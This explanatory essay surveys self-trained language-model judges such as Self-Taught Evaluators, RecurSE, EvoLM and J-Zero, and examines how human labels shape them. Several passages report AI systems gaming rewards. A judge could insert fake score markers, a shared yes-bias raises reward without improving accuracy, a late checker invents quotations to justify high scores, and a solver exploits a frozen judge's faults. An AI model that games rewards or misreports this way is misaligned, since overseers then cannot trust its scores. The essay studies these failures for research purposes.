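Judges that score answers one at a time tend to produce ties. A whole-number score from 0 to 5 has only six possible values, and good answers often cluster near the top. Yuan and colleagues had their judge score each answer three times and averaged the results, which allows 16 possible values. They did this because scores varied between attempts, but it should also have reduced the number of pairs they discarded for having equal scores.

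Comparing answers side by side avoids this problem, but the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of answers. Four answers form six pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 12 judgements, the same number as scoring each answer three times. With eight answers, the comparisons would take 56 judgements and the scoring 24.

A judge that must answer A or B also cannot report that two answers are equally good. The people who compared answers for MT-Bench could declare a tie, but Wang and colleagues left out the ties because their judge gives only binary verdicts. Its 78.9% agreement with people therefore covers only pairs where people preferred one answer. In use, the judge would still pick a winner between two equal answers, possibly for an irrelevant reason.

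The order of the answers is one such thing. Besides randomising the order during training, Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of judgements in favour of A and of B. They then tested the judge on HelpSteer2's validation pairs in both orders. If $a$ is the average accuracy over the two orders, and $d$ is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both, then the share that it gets right in only one order is

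$$2(a - d)$$

When the two answers swapped places, the verdict changed on $2(65.5 - 56.5) = 18.0\%$ of pairs before self-training and $2(71.0 - 60.6) = 20.8\%$ after five rounds. Self-training raised the judge's accuracy by 5.5 points on average but did not make its verdicts more consistent.

However, the judge did not generally favour one position. Before training, its accuracy was 65.2% with the answers in one order and 65.8% in the other. The unstable pairs look more like close calls, and some verdicts might have changed on a second attempt even with the order unchanged.

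Developers can also create ties outside the prompt. To compare two versions of their model, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers in both orders and counted a tie when the two verdicts conflicted. When they compared the versions trained with and without example judgements, 38.6% of the results were ties. Such a tie can mean that the answers are equally good, or only that GPT-4's choice was unstable.

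### A judge that earns its reward from a copy of itself

RecurSE uses a more detailed verdict. Liu and colleagues give the judge a conversation, a single answer and a numbered list of criteria. The judge reasons through the criteria, then writes yes or no for each. Another model can check these verdicts on specific requirements more easily than an overall preference.

The other model in this case is a copy of the judge. It reads everything the judge read, along with the judge's reasoning and verdicts. For each criterion, it also receives a higher-level criterion for checking whether the judge applied the original correctly. It then gives the whole judgement a score from 0 to 4. A 0 means every verdict was wrong and the explanation was very poor, a 2 means about half the verdicts were right, and a 4 means all the verdicts were right and the analysis was clear.

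This score is the judge's only reward. The judge writes eight judgements for each input, and if judgement $i$ receives the score $S_i$, its value for training is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{S_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that input. Training makes judgements with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely. After each step, the program copies the judge's new weights into the checker, so the two improve or deteriorate together.

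A separate program rejects any judgement that doesn't have exactly one readable verdict for each criterion. It also rejects any judgement containing the markers that normally surround the checker's score, because the judge could use them to insert a fake top score into the text the checker reads.

### Why two yes-or-no formats failed

Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler version, in which the checker answered yes or no for each criterion and the reward was the share of yes answers. They compared it with the 0-to-4 version from step 10 to step 100 of training.

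| | Yes-or-no checker | 0-to-4 checker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of yes verdicts | 0.730 → 0.791 | 0.707 → 0.695 |
| Reward | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.484 → 0.656 |
| Accuracy | 0.729 → 0.730 | 0.724 → 0.787 |

With the yes-or-no checker, the reward rose by half while accuracy stayed where it was. Liu and colleagues explain this by splitting the checker's score into parts:

$$S = aU + bB + \varepsilon$$

Here $U$ is the true quality of the judge's reasoning, $B$ is the tendency to write yes regardless of the merits, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ determine how strongly quality and bias affect the score. When the judge and checker share both their weights and their answer format, an update that makes the judge more likely to write yes does the same to the checker. Each yes from the checker adds to the reward, so $b$ is positive and the model can raise its reward through bias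 alone.

The way the rewards enter training adds a condition to this account. Only differences among the eight judgements matter, and the difference between one score and the average is

$$S_i - \mu = a(U_i - \bar{U}) + b(B_i - \bar{B}) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar{\varepsilon})$$

where the bars mark averages over the eight. If the checker simply became more lenient with all of them, the change would cancel out. Training reinforces the bias only when judgements with more yes verdicts score higher than the others on the same input.

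Having the checker write a number from 0 to 4 breaks the direct link, because becoming more likely to write "yes" doesn't by itself make it write "4". The first term then has more influence on which judgements training favours. Liu and colleagues don't claim that $b$ falls to zero, and other shortcuts may remain.

The experiment fits their explanation, because the share of yes verdicts rose in only one of the two versions. But besides changing the word that the checker writes, the new format replaced several small verdicts with an overall one, described what each score means and gave credit for a clear explanation. A better test would have the checker still answer criterion by criterion, but with words other than yes and no.

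### How much RecurSE improved its judges

Liu and colleagues trained three models using the 0-to-4 checker. The table gives the change in percentage points from each starting model to the version they selected.

| Model | Human-verified set | HealthBench | RubricBench | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +12.9 | +3.4 | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | +5.2 | +3.7 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +3.9 | +1.1 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

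The gains in the first column are the most favourable. That set consists of difficult criteria in the same style as the training data, and the researchers also used it to choose which saved version of each model to keep. They did not use the other benchmarks for that choice. HealthBench compares the judge's verdicts with physicians' verdicts, RubricBench tests whether the judge picks the preferred of two answers, and ProfBench uses experts' criteria for professional tasks. The judges improved on all three, but by less than four points.

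When the checker was updated alongside the judge, the judge's score on the human-verified set rose from 60.8% to 73.7%. When Liu and colleagues instead froze the checker as a copy of the untrained 9-billion-parameter model, the score rose only to 62.7%. With a separate checker three times as large, the judge reached 73.1% on that set and scored slightly higher on RubricBench than with the updated checker, but its HealthBench score fell from 82.5% to 79.8%.

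### Who wrote RecurSE's criteria

The criteria stayed fixed throughout this training. They came from a public dataset that Li, Zhao and colleagues built for about 110,000 requests (*RubricHub*, 2026). The requests came from existing collections, including WildChat, and covered medicine, science, writing, chat and following instructions.

Commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the criteria. For each request, they received a reference answer and produced a list of weighted requirements. A model merged the lists, removing only exact duplicates. A model then compared two strong answers to the same request and added stricter criteria to tell them apart. In the researchers' example, a check that some code is correct becomes a check that it handles an edge case within a certain running time.

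People wrote the general rules for writing criteria. Some of these rules are technical, such as that each criterion should test one thing and be verifiable from the answer. Others express views about what a good answer is. Criteria for medical, legal and financial topics must test for explicit cautions, referrals to professionals or a proper treatment of uncertainty. Criteria for answers that make recommendations must test whether the answer discusses both advantages and disadvantages. So the researchers had already decided, before any model wrote a criterion about medicine, that an overconfident medical answer should lose marks.

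The reference answer also shapes the criteria, because the model that writes them must treat it as authoritative and reward answers that match its rigour, structure and completeness. A habit of the reference answer's author, whether human or model, could then become a requirement, such as ending with a summary.

Liu and colleagues kept stronger models out of RecurSE's reward, but they trained the judge to apply standards that stronger models had written. The judge got better at deciding whether an answer meets a requirement, but the training didn't teach it which requirements are worth having.

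Experiments with RubricHub suggest that the content of the criteria affects training results substantially, at least as much as switching to a much larger grader. When Li and colleagues rewrote the criteria for an existing set of medical questions and used them to train a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 62.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.7 under the original criteria. In a separate experiment that kept their own criteria fixed, the score was 60.3 with a 7-billion-parameter grader and 66.2 with a 120-billion-parameter one. The two experiments used different training data, and the scores measure the trained model's answers, not a judge's accuracy.

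### From written principles to self-written criteria

Developers have replaced individual labels with written standards since at least 2022, when Anthropic published Constitutional AI. People wrote a short list of principles, and a language model used them to criticise and revise answers and to choose between them. The resulting data trained a reward model. Yuan and colleagues note that this reward model stayed fixed while it trained the final model.

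In SCOPE, a frozen copy of the starting model writes the criteria. Its criteria were good enough for SCOPE to match training on curated prompts overall, but because its weights were fixed, the copy could not learn to write better ones.

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a Qwen3-8B model to write the criteria for grading answers. The same model also writes the answers. A much smaller frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, acts as the judge and applies the criteria. The researchers consider a set of criteria useful if it helps this judge tell a better answer from a worse one.

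Let $J(q, r, a)$ be the score, from 0 to 1, that the judge gives to answer $a$ to request $q$ under criteria $r$. For a better answer $a^+$ and a worse one $a^-$, the reward for writing $r$ is

$$0.7\,\big[J(q, r, a^+) - J(q, r, a^-)\big] + 0.3\,F(r)$$

where $F(r)$ is 1 if the criteria follow a required file format and 0 if they don't. If the judge gives the two answers 0.8 and 0.5, correctly formatted criteria earn 0.51 and badly formatted ones earn 0.21. Training alternates, with 50 steps of learning to write criteria and then 50 steps of learning to answer well under them.

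The pairs come from a time-based rule that labels an answer from the current model as better than one the model wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, on the assumption that training has improved the model. Li and colleagues also describe two other rules, one that resembles the altered instructions of Self-Taught Evaluators and one that ranks an answer written with the criteria in view above one written without them. In their method section they use all three rules by default, but in their summary of experiments they list only the time-based rule as the main version.

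If training gives the model a bad habit, such as padding its answers, the time-based rule counts the padded answers as improvements. The criteria may then come to reward padding, which would strengthen the habit. The model's benchmark results suggest that this effect did not become dominant within the experiment's 500 steps, but it could in a longer run.

### What EvoLM's criteria achieved

Li and colleagues tested the criteria on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its questions have four answers to choose from, so guessing would score about 25%. Li and colleagues also trained a model with each source of reward and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks.

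| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 67.5 |
| Criteria from GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 66.7 |
| Criteria from EvoLM | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| Criteria from Rubric-ARM, which uses labelled preferences | 56.1 | 67.5 |
| Skywork reward model, without written criteria | 86.4 | 59.7 |

EvoLM's criteria scored 9.4 points higher than GPT-4.1's on RewardBench 2. The 25.7% advantage in the paper's abstract is this gap divided by GPT-4.1's score. Rubric-ARM, an earlier system that trains both the criteria writer and the judge on labelled preferences, scored higher than EvoLM. Labels therefore still helped with recognising good answers, but they did not make the trained model better, although differences of one or two points in the last column are hard to interpret.

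The reward model was the most accurate judge in the table but produced the worst trained model. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which a model learns to exploit the faults of a fixed reward. Accuracy on fixed answer pairs is evidently a poor guide to how well a judge will work as a training signal.

The criteria also became more specific. Those that were only a short label, such as "clarity", fell from 21.9% to 0.3% of the total, while those that stated an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In one example, the task is to find the largest area for a perimeter of 48. The trained model puts 80% of the weight on a criterion that gives the correct area as 144, so the small judge only has to look for that number.

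Giving a weak judge written criteria makes it more reliable, but moves the difficult part of the work to the model that writes them. If that model misunderstands the subject, the judge will mark down correct answers and mark up answers that contain the same mistake. Such answers are quite likely because the same model writes them. Mathematics problems with known solutions would reveal these errors, but advice and creative writing may have nothing to check against.

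### What people still decide in EvoLM

No person writes criteria or labels answers in EvoLM, but people still supply much of the training setup. The roughly 271,000 requests come from a public collection that includes WildChat conversations. Researchers wrote the labelling rules, the prompts and the required format, and they chose the frozen judge. Training also penalises the criteria-writing model for moving away from its starting point, so the criteria it writes remain tied to what Qwen3-8B had already learned.

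Without the reward for following the required format, the share of validly formatted criteria fell from over 85% to 23%, and the RewardBench 2 score dropped from 46.0 to 37.2. Rewording the prompt for writing criteria affected the score much less. A version that called for five to ten criteria and no "dealbreakers" scored 38.9, compared with 37.9 for the main prompt under the same reward. This one-point difference is far smaller than the gap between the two scoring prompts for Llama 2, though the tasks are different and the newer model is much more capable.

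The frozen judge strongly affects how good the criteria appear. In runs with judges from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 22.1 to 67.6, while the trained models' averages stayed between 66.5 and 69.3. Criteria developed with one judge also don't always suit another. EvoLM's criteria outscored the untrained model's by 22.7 points when Qwen3-8B applied them and by 3.4 points when OLMo-3-7B did. With Mistral-7B, they scored slightly lower on RewardBench 2, 28.7 compared with 30.1, but higher on a second benchmark.

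Li and colleagues also compared the self-written criteria with those of human experts. GPT-4.1 used the experts' criteria to rank pairs of answers to questions from HealthBench and ResearchQA. The small judge then ranked the same pairs using criteria written by EvoLM and, separately, criteria written by GPT-4.1. With EvoLM's criteria, it agreed with the expert-based ranking on 58.4% of HealthBench pairs and 59.3% of ResearchQA pairs. With GPT-4.1's criteria, it agreed on 52.5% and 51.0%.

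These figures are modest, since guessing would score about 50%. They show that a very small model could apply EvoLM's criteria better than GPT-4.1's, which is what EvoLM's training rewarded, but not that EvoLM's criteria were closer in content to the experts'. GPT-4.1's criteria may have been just as sound but too demanding for a judge of that size. Having a strong judge apply all the sets, including the experts' own, would separate the quality of the criteria from the limits of the judge.

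## Human labels used to select, stop and score the judge

Developers try different prompts and save a judge's weights at intervals, so they have to decide which version to keep. They can use the human labels in a selection set to make that decision without training the judge on them.

Suppose that training saves versions $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ and that $H$ is a set of human labels. The developer keeps version

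$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_t M(\theta_t, H)$$

where $M$ is a measure such as accuracy. Different labels would leave every $\theta_t$ unchanged but could change which one the developer keeps. Stopping early is the same kind of choice, except that the developer never finds out how later versions would have scored. Yuan and colleagues' comparison of two judge prompts against human rankings also belongs here if the result decides which prompt a developer uses.

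When labels are used only to report a score, the developer settles on a version of the judge before calculating $M$, so different labels would change the published number but not the judge. If a worse score would have led the developer to keep a different version, the labels were also used to select the judge.

Published descriptions don't always include the source of the labels used to select a judge. Wang and colleagues chose between versions of their judge by accuracy and position bias on a held-out set, but they don't specify in their account of the training where that set's labels came from. In the experiment that mixed constructed pairs with HelpSteer2 annotations, they chose the version partly by its accuracy on HelpSteer2's validation labels, which came from people.

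### Stopping on the benchmarks that appear in the results

Lin and colleagues used the same two benchmarks to decide when to stop training their vision-language judge and to report its performance. They planned to stop when relative improvement was less than 1% over three consecutive rounds on either benchmark.

| Round | VL-RewardBench | Relative change | Multimodal RewardBench | Relative change |
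|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.383 | – | 0.499 | – |
| 1 | 0.452 | +18.0% | 0.519 | +4.0% |
| 2 | 0.521 | +15.3% | 0.521 | +0.4% |
| 3 | 0.488 | −6.3% | 0.538 | +3.3% |
| 4 | 0.538 | +10.2% | 0.539 | +0.2% |

The reported scores don't show such a plateau. Lin and colleagues mention diminishing returns after round 4, so they may have trained for more rounds without publishing the scores. Either way, the benchmark labels influenced how many rounds of training the judge received. People supplied some of those labels. VL-RewardBench combines human-verified labels with labels from AI models, and Multimodal RewardBench uses correct answers and expert annotations.

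Choosing a version by its test score tends to inflate that score. If five versions were equally good and each measured score had an independent random error of about 1.5 percentage points, the highest score would overstate the judge's accuracy by about 1.7 points on average. Real versions answer the same questions, so their errors overlap and the effect is smaller. This effect could not explain the 15.5-point gain on VL-RewardBench, but it matters more for the 4-point gain on Multimodal RewardBench. The reported score also depends on the stopping rule. If the researchers had stopped when the VL-RewardBench score first fell, they would have kept the second-round judge and reported 0.521.

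Chu and colleagues did use a rule of that kind for J-Zero. They stopped training when the average score on either checkable or open-ended tasks began to fall, and kept the last version before the decline. They applied the same rule to the rival systems R-Zero and G-Zero, which peaked at the second iteration. J-Zero's main run was still improving when it ended at the tenth, so in that comparison the rule mainly helped the rivals, whose reported results came from their best versions.

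J-Zero's stopping rule also relied on a different kind of human input, namely test questions and reference answers rather than preference labels. The rule used scores for the Solver's answers, not the Judge's verdicts, and these scores came from answer keys, automatic checks and model judges. The researchers kept the Judge that had trained alongside the best-scoring Solver. They also tested the Judge on RM-Bench at every iteration, but used those labels only for reporting.

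### How RecurSE decides when to stop

Liu and colleagues chose a version of RecurSE's judge using data kept separate from most of their final tests. This selection set has 100 prompts, 20 each from chat, instruction following, medicine, science and writing, with an average of 2.5 difficult criteria per prompt. A language model drafted a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion, and people checked the drafts. None of these labels were used in the training reward.

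Accuracy on this set would be an obvious way to choose a version, but it would leave out half of the system. RecurSE's reward comes from a copy of the judge acting as a checker, and the judge's verdicts can improve while the checker's scores get worse. Liu and colleagues therefore track both in one number:

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}$$

Here $A$ is the judge's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the human-verified ones, and $e$ is the checker's average error as a fraction of its 0-to-4 scale. The correct score for a judgement is four times the share of its verdicts that are right. If half are right, the correct score is 2, and a checker that gives a 3 has an error of $|3-2|/4 = 0.25$.

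The checker's error counts double because training depends on the difference between two scores. That difference can be wrong by as much as the errors in the two scores combined, or at most $2e$ on average. The researchers took the weight from this bound before looking at the results.

An invented case shows how the formula works. Suppose that between two saved versions the judge's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.74, while the checker's error rises from 0.20 to 0.28. Then

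$$V_{\text{earlier}} = \frac{0.70 + 2(0.80)}{3} \approx 0.767, \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \frac{0.74 + 2(0.72)}{3} \approx 0.727$$

and the developer keeps the earlier version, even though its verdicts are less accurate. Accuracy would have had to rise by 0.16 to make up for the extra checker error.

The monitor is a rough guide to the quality of the reward. If a checker scored every judgement one point too high, $V$ would fall, but training would not suffer because the ranking would still be correct. The correct score also depends only on the verdicts, while the checker is instructed to consider the explanation as well. $V$ therefore counts it as an error when a checker follows its instructions and marks down a right verdict for bad reasoning.

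### What happened when training continued

Liu and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter judge for 200 steps and calculated $V$ every ten steps. $V$ peaked at 0.742 on step 130. The table shows how the judge changed over the last 70 steps.

| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-verified selection set | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria for the same 100 prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
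| HealthBench (physicians' verdicts) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| RubricBench (preferred answers) | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| ProfBench (professional tasks) | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| CheckEval (correlation with ratings of summaries) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

The judge kept improving on the human-verified criteria but got worse on everything else. On three of the six tests, it finished with a lower score than it started with. A developer who looked only at agreement with the human-verified labels would have thought training was still going well.

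The checker's average error fell from 1.64 points on the 0-to-4 scale to 1.03 at step 130, then rose to 1.32 by step 200. Liu and colleagues read its late output and found that it gave scores of 3 or 4 to mediocre judgements and sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score. Some of its reasoning used up the available space before it gave a score.

The researchers measured how much the monitor helped by comparing each way of choosing a version with the best score reached at any point. On the four tests in the last rows of the table, the version at step 130 fell short of that best score by an average of 1.2 points. Selecting by accuracy on the selection set alone would have meant using step 180, which fell short by an average of 5.4 points. The same human labels could therefore lead to a good or poor choice, depending on what the researchers used them to measure.

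This evidence comes mostly from one training run. For the Gemma model, selecting by accuracy alone gave the same version as using the monitor, and stopping late did little harm. The 27-billion-parameter model trained for only 75 steps, and its final version scored 81.9% on RubricBench, compared with 80.6% for the selected one.

100 prompts are also too few to locate the peak precisely. The published accuracy and checker error give a $V$ of about 0.70 at step 200, which is within the 95% interval for step 130 (0.685 to 0.797). Both versions judged the same prompts, so comparing them directly would be more precise than this overlap suggests. Liu and colleagues repeated the selection three times, leaving out a different third of the prompts each time, and got step 130 twice and step 140 once.

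### One judge measured against three benchmarks

Human labels also determine how large an improvement appears. Wang and colleagues tested every round of Self-Taught Evaluators on three benchmarks, and the results differed widely.

| Round | RewardBench accuracy | HelpSteer2 average accuracy | MT-Bench agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.4% | 65.5% | 77.8% |
| 1 | 83.9% | 68.4% | 79.0% |
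| 2 | 86.0% | 69.5% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 70.8% | 78.9% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 71.0% | 78.9% |
| Total gain (points) | 12.9 | 5.5 | 1.1 |

Self-training removed about 52% of the starting model's errors on RewardBench, 16% on HelpSteer2 and 5% on MT-Bench. A developer would keep the fifth-round judge if choosing by RewardBench, the fourth-round judge if choosing by HelpSteer2 and the first-round judge if choosing by MT-Bench.

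Differences in how the labels were made probably explain much of this. RewardBench draws on existing test sets, and people helped write and check the material, but many of its pairs were built so that one answer is better, which determines the label. For example, one answer may contain working code and the other a bug, or one may refuse a dangerous request that the other carries out. The judge also trained on pairs constructed to have a winner, and this similarity may have helped it.

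For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues added up the annotators' ratings of each answer and counted the one with the higher total as better. This label doesn't use any annotator's direct choice between the two answers, and a tiny difference in totals can decide it. It can also depend on how the ratings are weighted. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether this test used the same weights as their training labels, which penalise verbosity. If one answer scores one point higher on helpfulness and two points higher on verbosity, and the two are otherwise equal, it loses narrowly under those weights but wins by 3 points in a plain sum.

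For MT-Bench, people read two answers and voted for one or declared a tie. These votes are the closest of the three to ordinary human preferences, but disagreement among voters limits how high a judge can score. If three people in four prefer answer A, a judge that always picks A will match only 75% of the votes on that pair. GPT-4 scored 79.1% on the same test, so the starting model may have had little room to improve. Scores after training ranged from 77.5% to 79.0%, a wider spread than the total gain, so there is no clear sign of progress after the first round.

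The 12.9-point gain is therefore good evidence that the judge got better at recognising fairly clear faults, but much weaker evidence that it came to share people's preferences between two reasonable answers.

### What an agreement score can establish

A judge's average agreement with careful human labels can hide a serious weakness, because the average includes both easy and hard questions. Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had people mark whether 1,200 answers from language models were correct, then tested how well other models could grade those answers. A judge could agree closely with people overall and still do badly on questions it could not answer itself.

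Suppose, to take an invented case, that a judge can answer 80% of the questions in a test. It grades answers to those with 95% accuracy and answers to the rest with 60% accuracy. Its overall score is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88$$

which looks respectable, although the judge is close to guessing on one question in five. Those may be the questions on which the developer most needs help. Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. With good reference answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more than GPT-4o did with machine-written ones. Human work was still necessary, but it went into answering the questions instead of choosing between answers.

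*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accurate verdicts make a judge useful for training other models. One version of the judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, true or false, and the other rated the answer on each criterion from 0 to 10. The researchers used the judge to train two small models on medical and scientific questions, then scored the models on four test sets.

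With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. Yet the judge was less accurate with ratings in all four settings where its accuracy was measured. Most of the improvements were small, but one trained model's score rose from 0.557 to 0.589 on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions. With a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ratings produced the better model in only three of eight comparisons.

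Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the number of ties. Training used differences in score between eight answers to the same question, so it could not favour one tied answer over another. Suppose two answers each meet four of five equally important criteria. True-or-false verdicts give both a score of 0.8. If the judge instead gives the first answer 9 for each criterion it meets, the second answer 7, and both answers 3 for the one they miss, the averages are 7.8 and 6.2, and training can favour the first answer. The order can be right even if some of the individual ratings are wrong.

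The "gold" verdicts in this accuracy test came from a majority vote of three larger models, not from people. One of those models, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the trained models' answers. The mismatch between the two measurements is more interesting because they shared part of their standard. But the experiment can't show how often agreement with people fails to predict usefulness.

Accuracy and usefulness did tend to fall together when the judge assessed all the criteria at once instead of one at a time. Its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and it produced a better model in only six of 16 comparisons. So accuracy is informative, but a developer who chose the verdict format by accuracy alone would have made the wrong choice for GPT-OSS-20B. The mismatch was more extreme in the earlier comparison of reward sources for EvoLM, where the most accurate judge produced the worst trained model.

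A judge's usefulness also depends on how it is used. When Zhang and colleagues had a judge pick the best of several finished answers, its choice beat a single direct answer in all 32 settings. But when GPT-OSS-20B guided Llama-3.1-8B through science questions by scoring partly written answers, the final score fell from 55.1 to 40.5 with the smallest search budget and to 51.0 with the largest. Measuring the judge's accuracy on finished answers would not have revealed this drop.

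In RecurSE, a more accurate judge was also more useful. Liu and colleagues used the judge from step 130 to label preference pairs, then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on them. The model scored 81.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 79.0 when the untrained judge supplied the labels. It also scored 1.6 and 1.8 points higher on two tests of following guidelines and procedures. They did not repeat this with the judge from step 200, so they did not test whether their monitor picks the more useful version as well as the more accurate one.

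### Does validation count as supervision?

A defender of self-training can reply that developers ought to check a judge against people, and that checking a judge is different from training it. If every human label counted as supervision, no validated judge could qualify as self-trained, and developers would have a reason to skip validation. Liu and colleagues take a similar view, describing people as staying "over" the loop, where they set standards and verify a small sample while models do the rest.

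This reply is convincing for labels used only to produce a final score, and partly convincing for labels used to select a version of the judge. RecurSE's judge saw about 4,160 training prompts by step 130, while the selection set had 100. Choosing among 20 saved versions also conveys far less information than labelling thousands of examples, although such choices can add up over repeated rounds.

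RecurSE trained without human labels in its reward, but it used 100 human-verified prompts to decide when to stop training, and that decision had a large effect on the result. Stopping at step 130 gave the judge a gain of 3.4 points on HealthBench. If training had run for all 200 planned steps, the gain would have been 0.4 points, and the judge would have been worse than the starting model on CheckEval and ProfBench. A description of how the researchers obtained the finished judge therefore has to include those prompts.

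Labels written by models may be able to replace those human labels. A panel of language models labeled the test that covered every criterion for the same 100 prompts, and a Claude model settled disagreements. Accuracy on that test also peaked at step 130 and then fell, so in this run a developer could have found the same stopping point without human labels. Liu and colleagues used the test only to confirm their choice, and they do not report whether model-written labels would have worked as well for the other two judges.

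## Whether human influence fades over repeated rounds

A judge in its fifth round of self-training learns from verdicts that the fourth-round judge wrote, and people may have read none of them. Human influence might weaken with each round until the judge applies standards that did not come from people. The judge could also be applying the original human standards more skilfully, or drifting from them as each round copies the mistakes of the last. Most of the experiments suggest that early rounds make better use of the human input, and that later rounds drift unless something constrains them. None of the experiments shows a judge gaining information about what people want beyond what its human input contained.

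### A limit on what later rounds can learn about people

Let $H$ be what people want from an answer, and let $S$ be all the human inputs to the judge's training, from the starting model to the judge prompt. The mutual information $I(H;S)$ measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about $H$ someone could remove by studying $S$ with unlimited time and computing power.

Each round produces a judge $J_t$ from the previous judge, the human inputs and some fresh random numbers $R_t$, which decide, for example, which words a model samples:

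$$J_t = f_t(J_{t-1}, S, R_t)$$

The previous judge came about in the same way, so $J_t$ ultimately depends only on $S$ and the random numbers from all the rounds, $R$. It follows that

$$I(H; J_t) \le I(H; S, R) = I(H; S) + I(H; R \mid S) = I(H; S)$$

The first step is the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory: no calculation on data can increase the information the data carry about something else. The term $I(H; R \mid S)$ is zero because fresh random numbers contain no information about what people want, even when $S$ is known. The limit does not depend on the number of rounds.

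If a round used only the previous judge and not $S$, the same argument would give $I(H; J_t) \le I(H; J_{t-1})$, and any information lost in one round would stay lost. Self-Taught Evaluators avoids this by training from the same Llama model each time, so a bad round can't erase what that model contains. Systems that keep training the latest model have less protection against this loss.

Human labels used for selection raise the limit slightly. If a developer uses them to choose one of $k$ checkpoints (saved versions of the judge), the choice itself carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so the selected judge $J^*$ satisfies

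$$I(H; J^*) \le I(H; S) + \log_2 k$$

Choosing among ten checkpoints adds at most 3.3 bits, and choosing among the 20 saved versions of RecurSE's judge adds at most 4.3. A single human preference label carries at most one bit, so choosing among ten checkpoints conveys no more than four labels could. Choosing among ten versions in each of five rounds could add up to 16.6 bits.

### Why accuracy can rise anyway

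The limit applies to what someone could work out from $S$ in principle, and a real judge works out much less. Yasunaga and colleagues made their judge much more accurate just by changing how they read its scores. The judge's weights stayed the same, so it contained no more information about people. Training can have a similar effect. A starting model may have been trained on thousands of complaints about padded answers without applying them when it judges, and further training on judging could make that information usable.

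Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind RecurSE, put this formally in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. Their example is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but extremely hard to reverse. If $Y = f(X)$ and each output comes from only one input, someone with unlimited computing power could work out either $X$ or $Y$ from the other with certainty. A learner with limited computing power can predict $Y$ from $X$ but not $X$ from $Y$. For such a learner, processing a fixed source of information can reveal structure that it couldn't use before.

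The limit is probably also far above what any current judge uses. A starting model was trained on much of what people have written, including reviews, arguments and advice. So when a loop stops improving after two or three rounds, the cause is more likely a fault in the training than a shortage of information in $S$.

The number of bits in an input also doesn't indicate how much the input matters. Suppose a judge sorts answers perfectly into two groups but has no information about which group people prefer. A single bit then determines whether it is right about every pair or wrong about every pair. In RecurSE, a less extreme case, a choice worth at most 4.3 bits separated a clearly improved judge from one that had lost most of its gains.

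### J-Zero with and without a frozen judge

Chu and colleagues tested whether continuing to train the judge helps. In one version of J-Zero they updated the judge at every iteration, and in another they left the ready-made reward model unchanged. They ran both versions with judges of 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the average scores of the Solver, the model that learns to answer.

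| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| 8B judge, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8B judge, updated | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3B judge, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B judge, updated | 52.62 | 22.33 |

With the larger judge, the frozen version kept pace with the updated version for three iterations and then levelled off, while the updated version improved through all ten. Chu and colleagues compare each version at its best checkpoint, so a late collapse in the frozen run can't explain why it scored 1.66 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones.

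The Solver still achieved 82% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones when its judge learned nothing during the loop. Most of the gain therefore required no more knowledge of human preferences than the reward model had at the start.

Chu and colleagues argue that the Solver plateaus once it has mastered every distinction the frozen judge can make, because the judge's scores then no longer separate good answers from bad ones. But on open-ended tasks, the Solver trained with the frozen 3B judge scored 3.21 points higher than the one trained with the frozen 8B judge. If the judge's knowledge set the limit, one would expect the larger judge to allow a higher score. The Solver may instead have learned to exploit particular faults in each frozen judge, such as a tendency to overrate polished prose, and updating the judge may have removed those faults as they began to matter. This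 would fit the updated judge's improvement on RM-Bench, which came mainly on pairs where the better answer was the plainer one. The differences could also be partly due to chance.

Under either explanation, the judge probably made better use of existing knowledge. Its new training pairs contained the Solver's latest answers but no human reactions to them. The labels came from two rules, and $S$ already included the researchers' assumptions behind those rules. If people have a preference that neither the reward model nor the rules reflect, more iterations would not reveal it.

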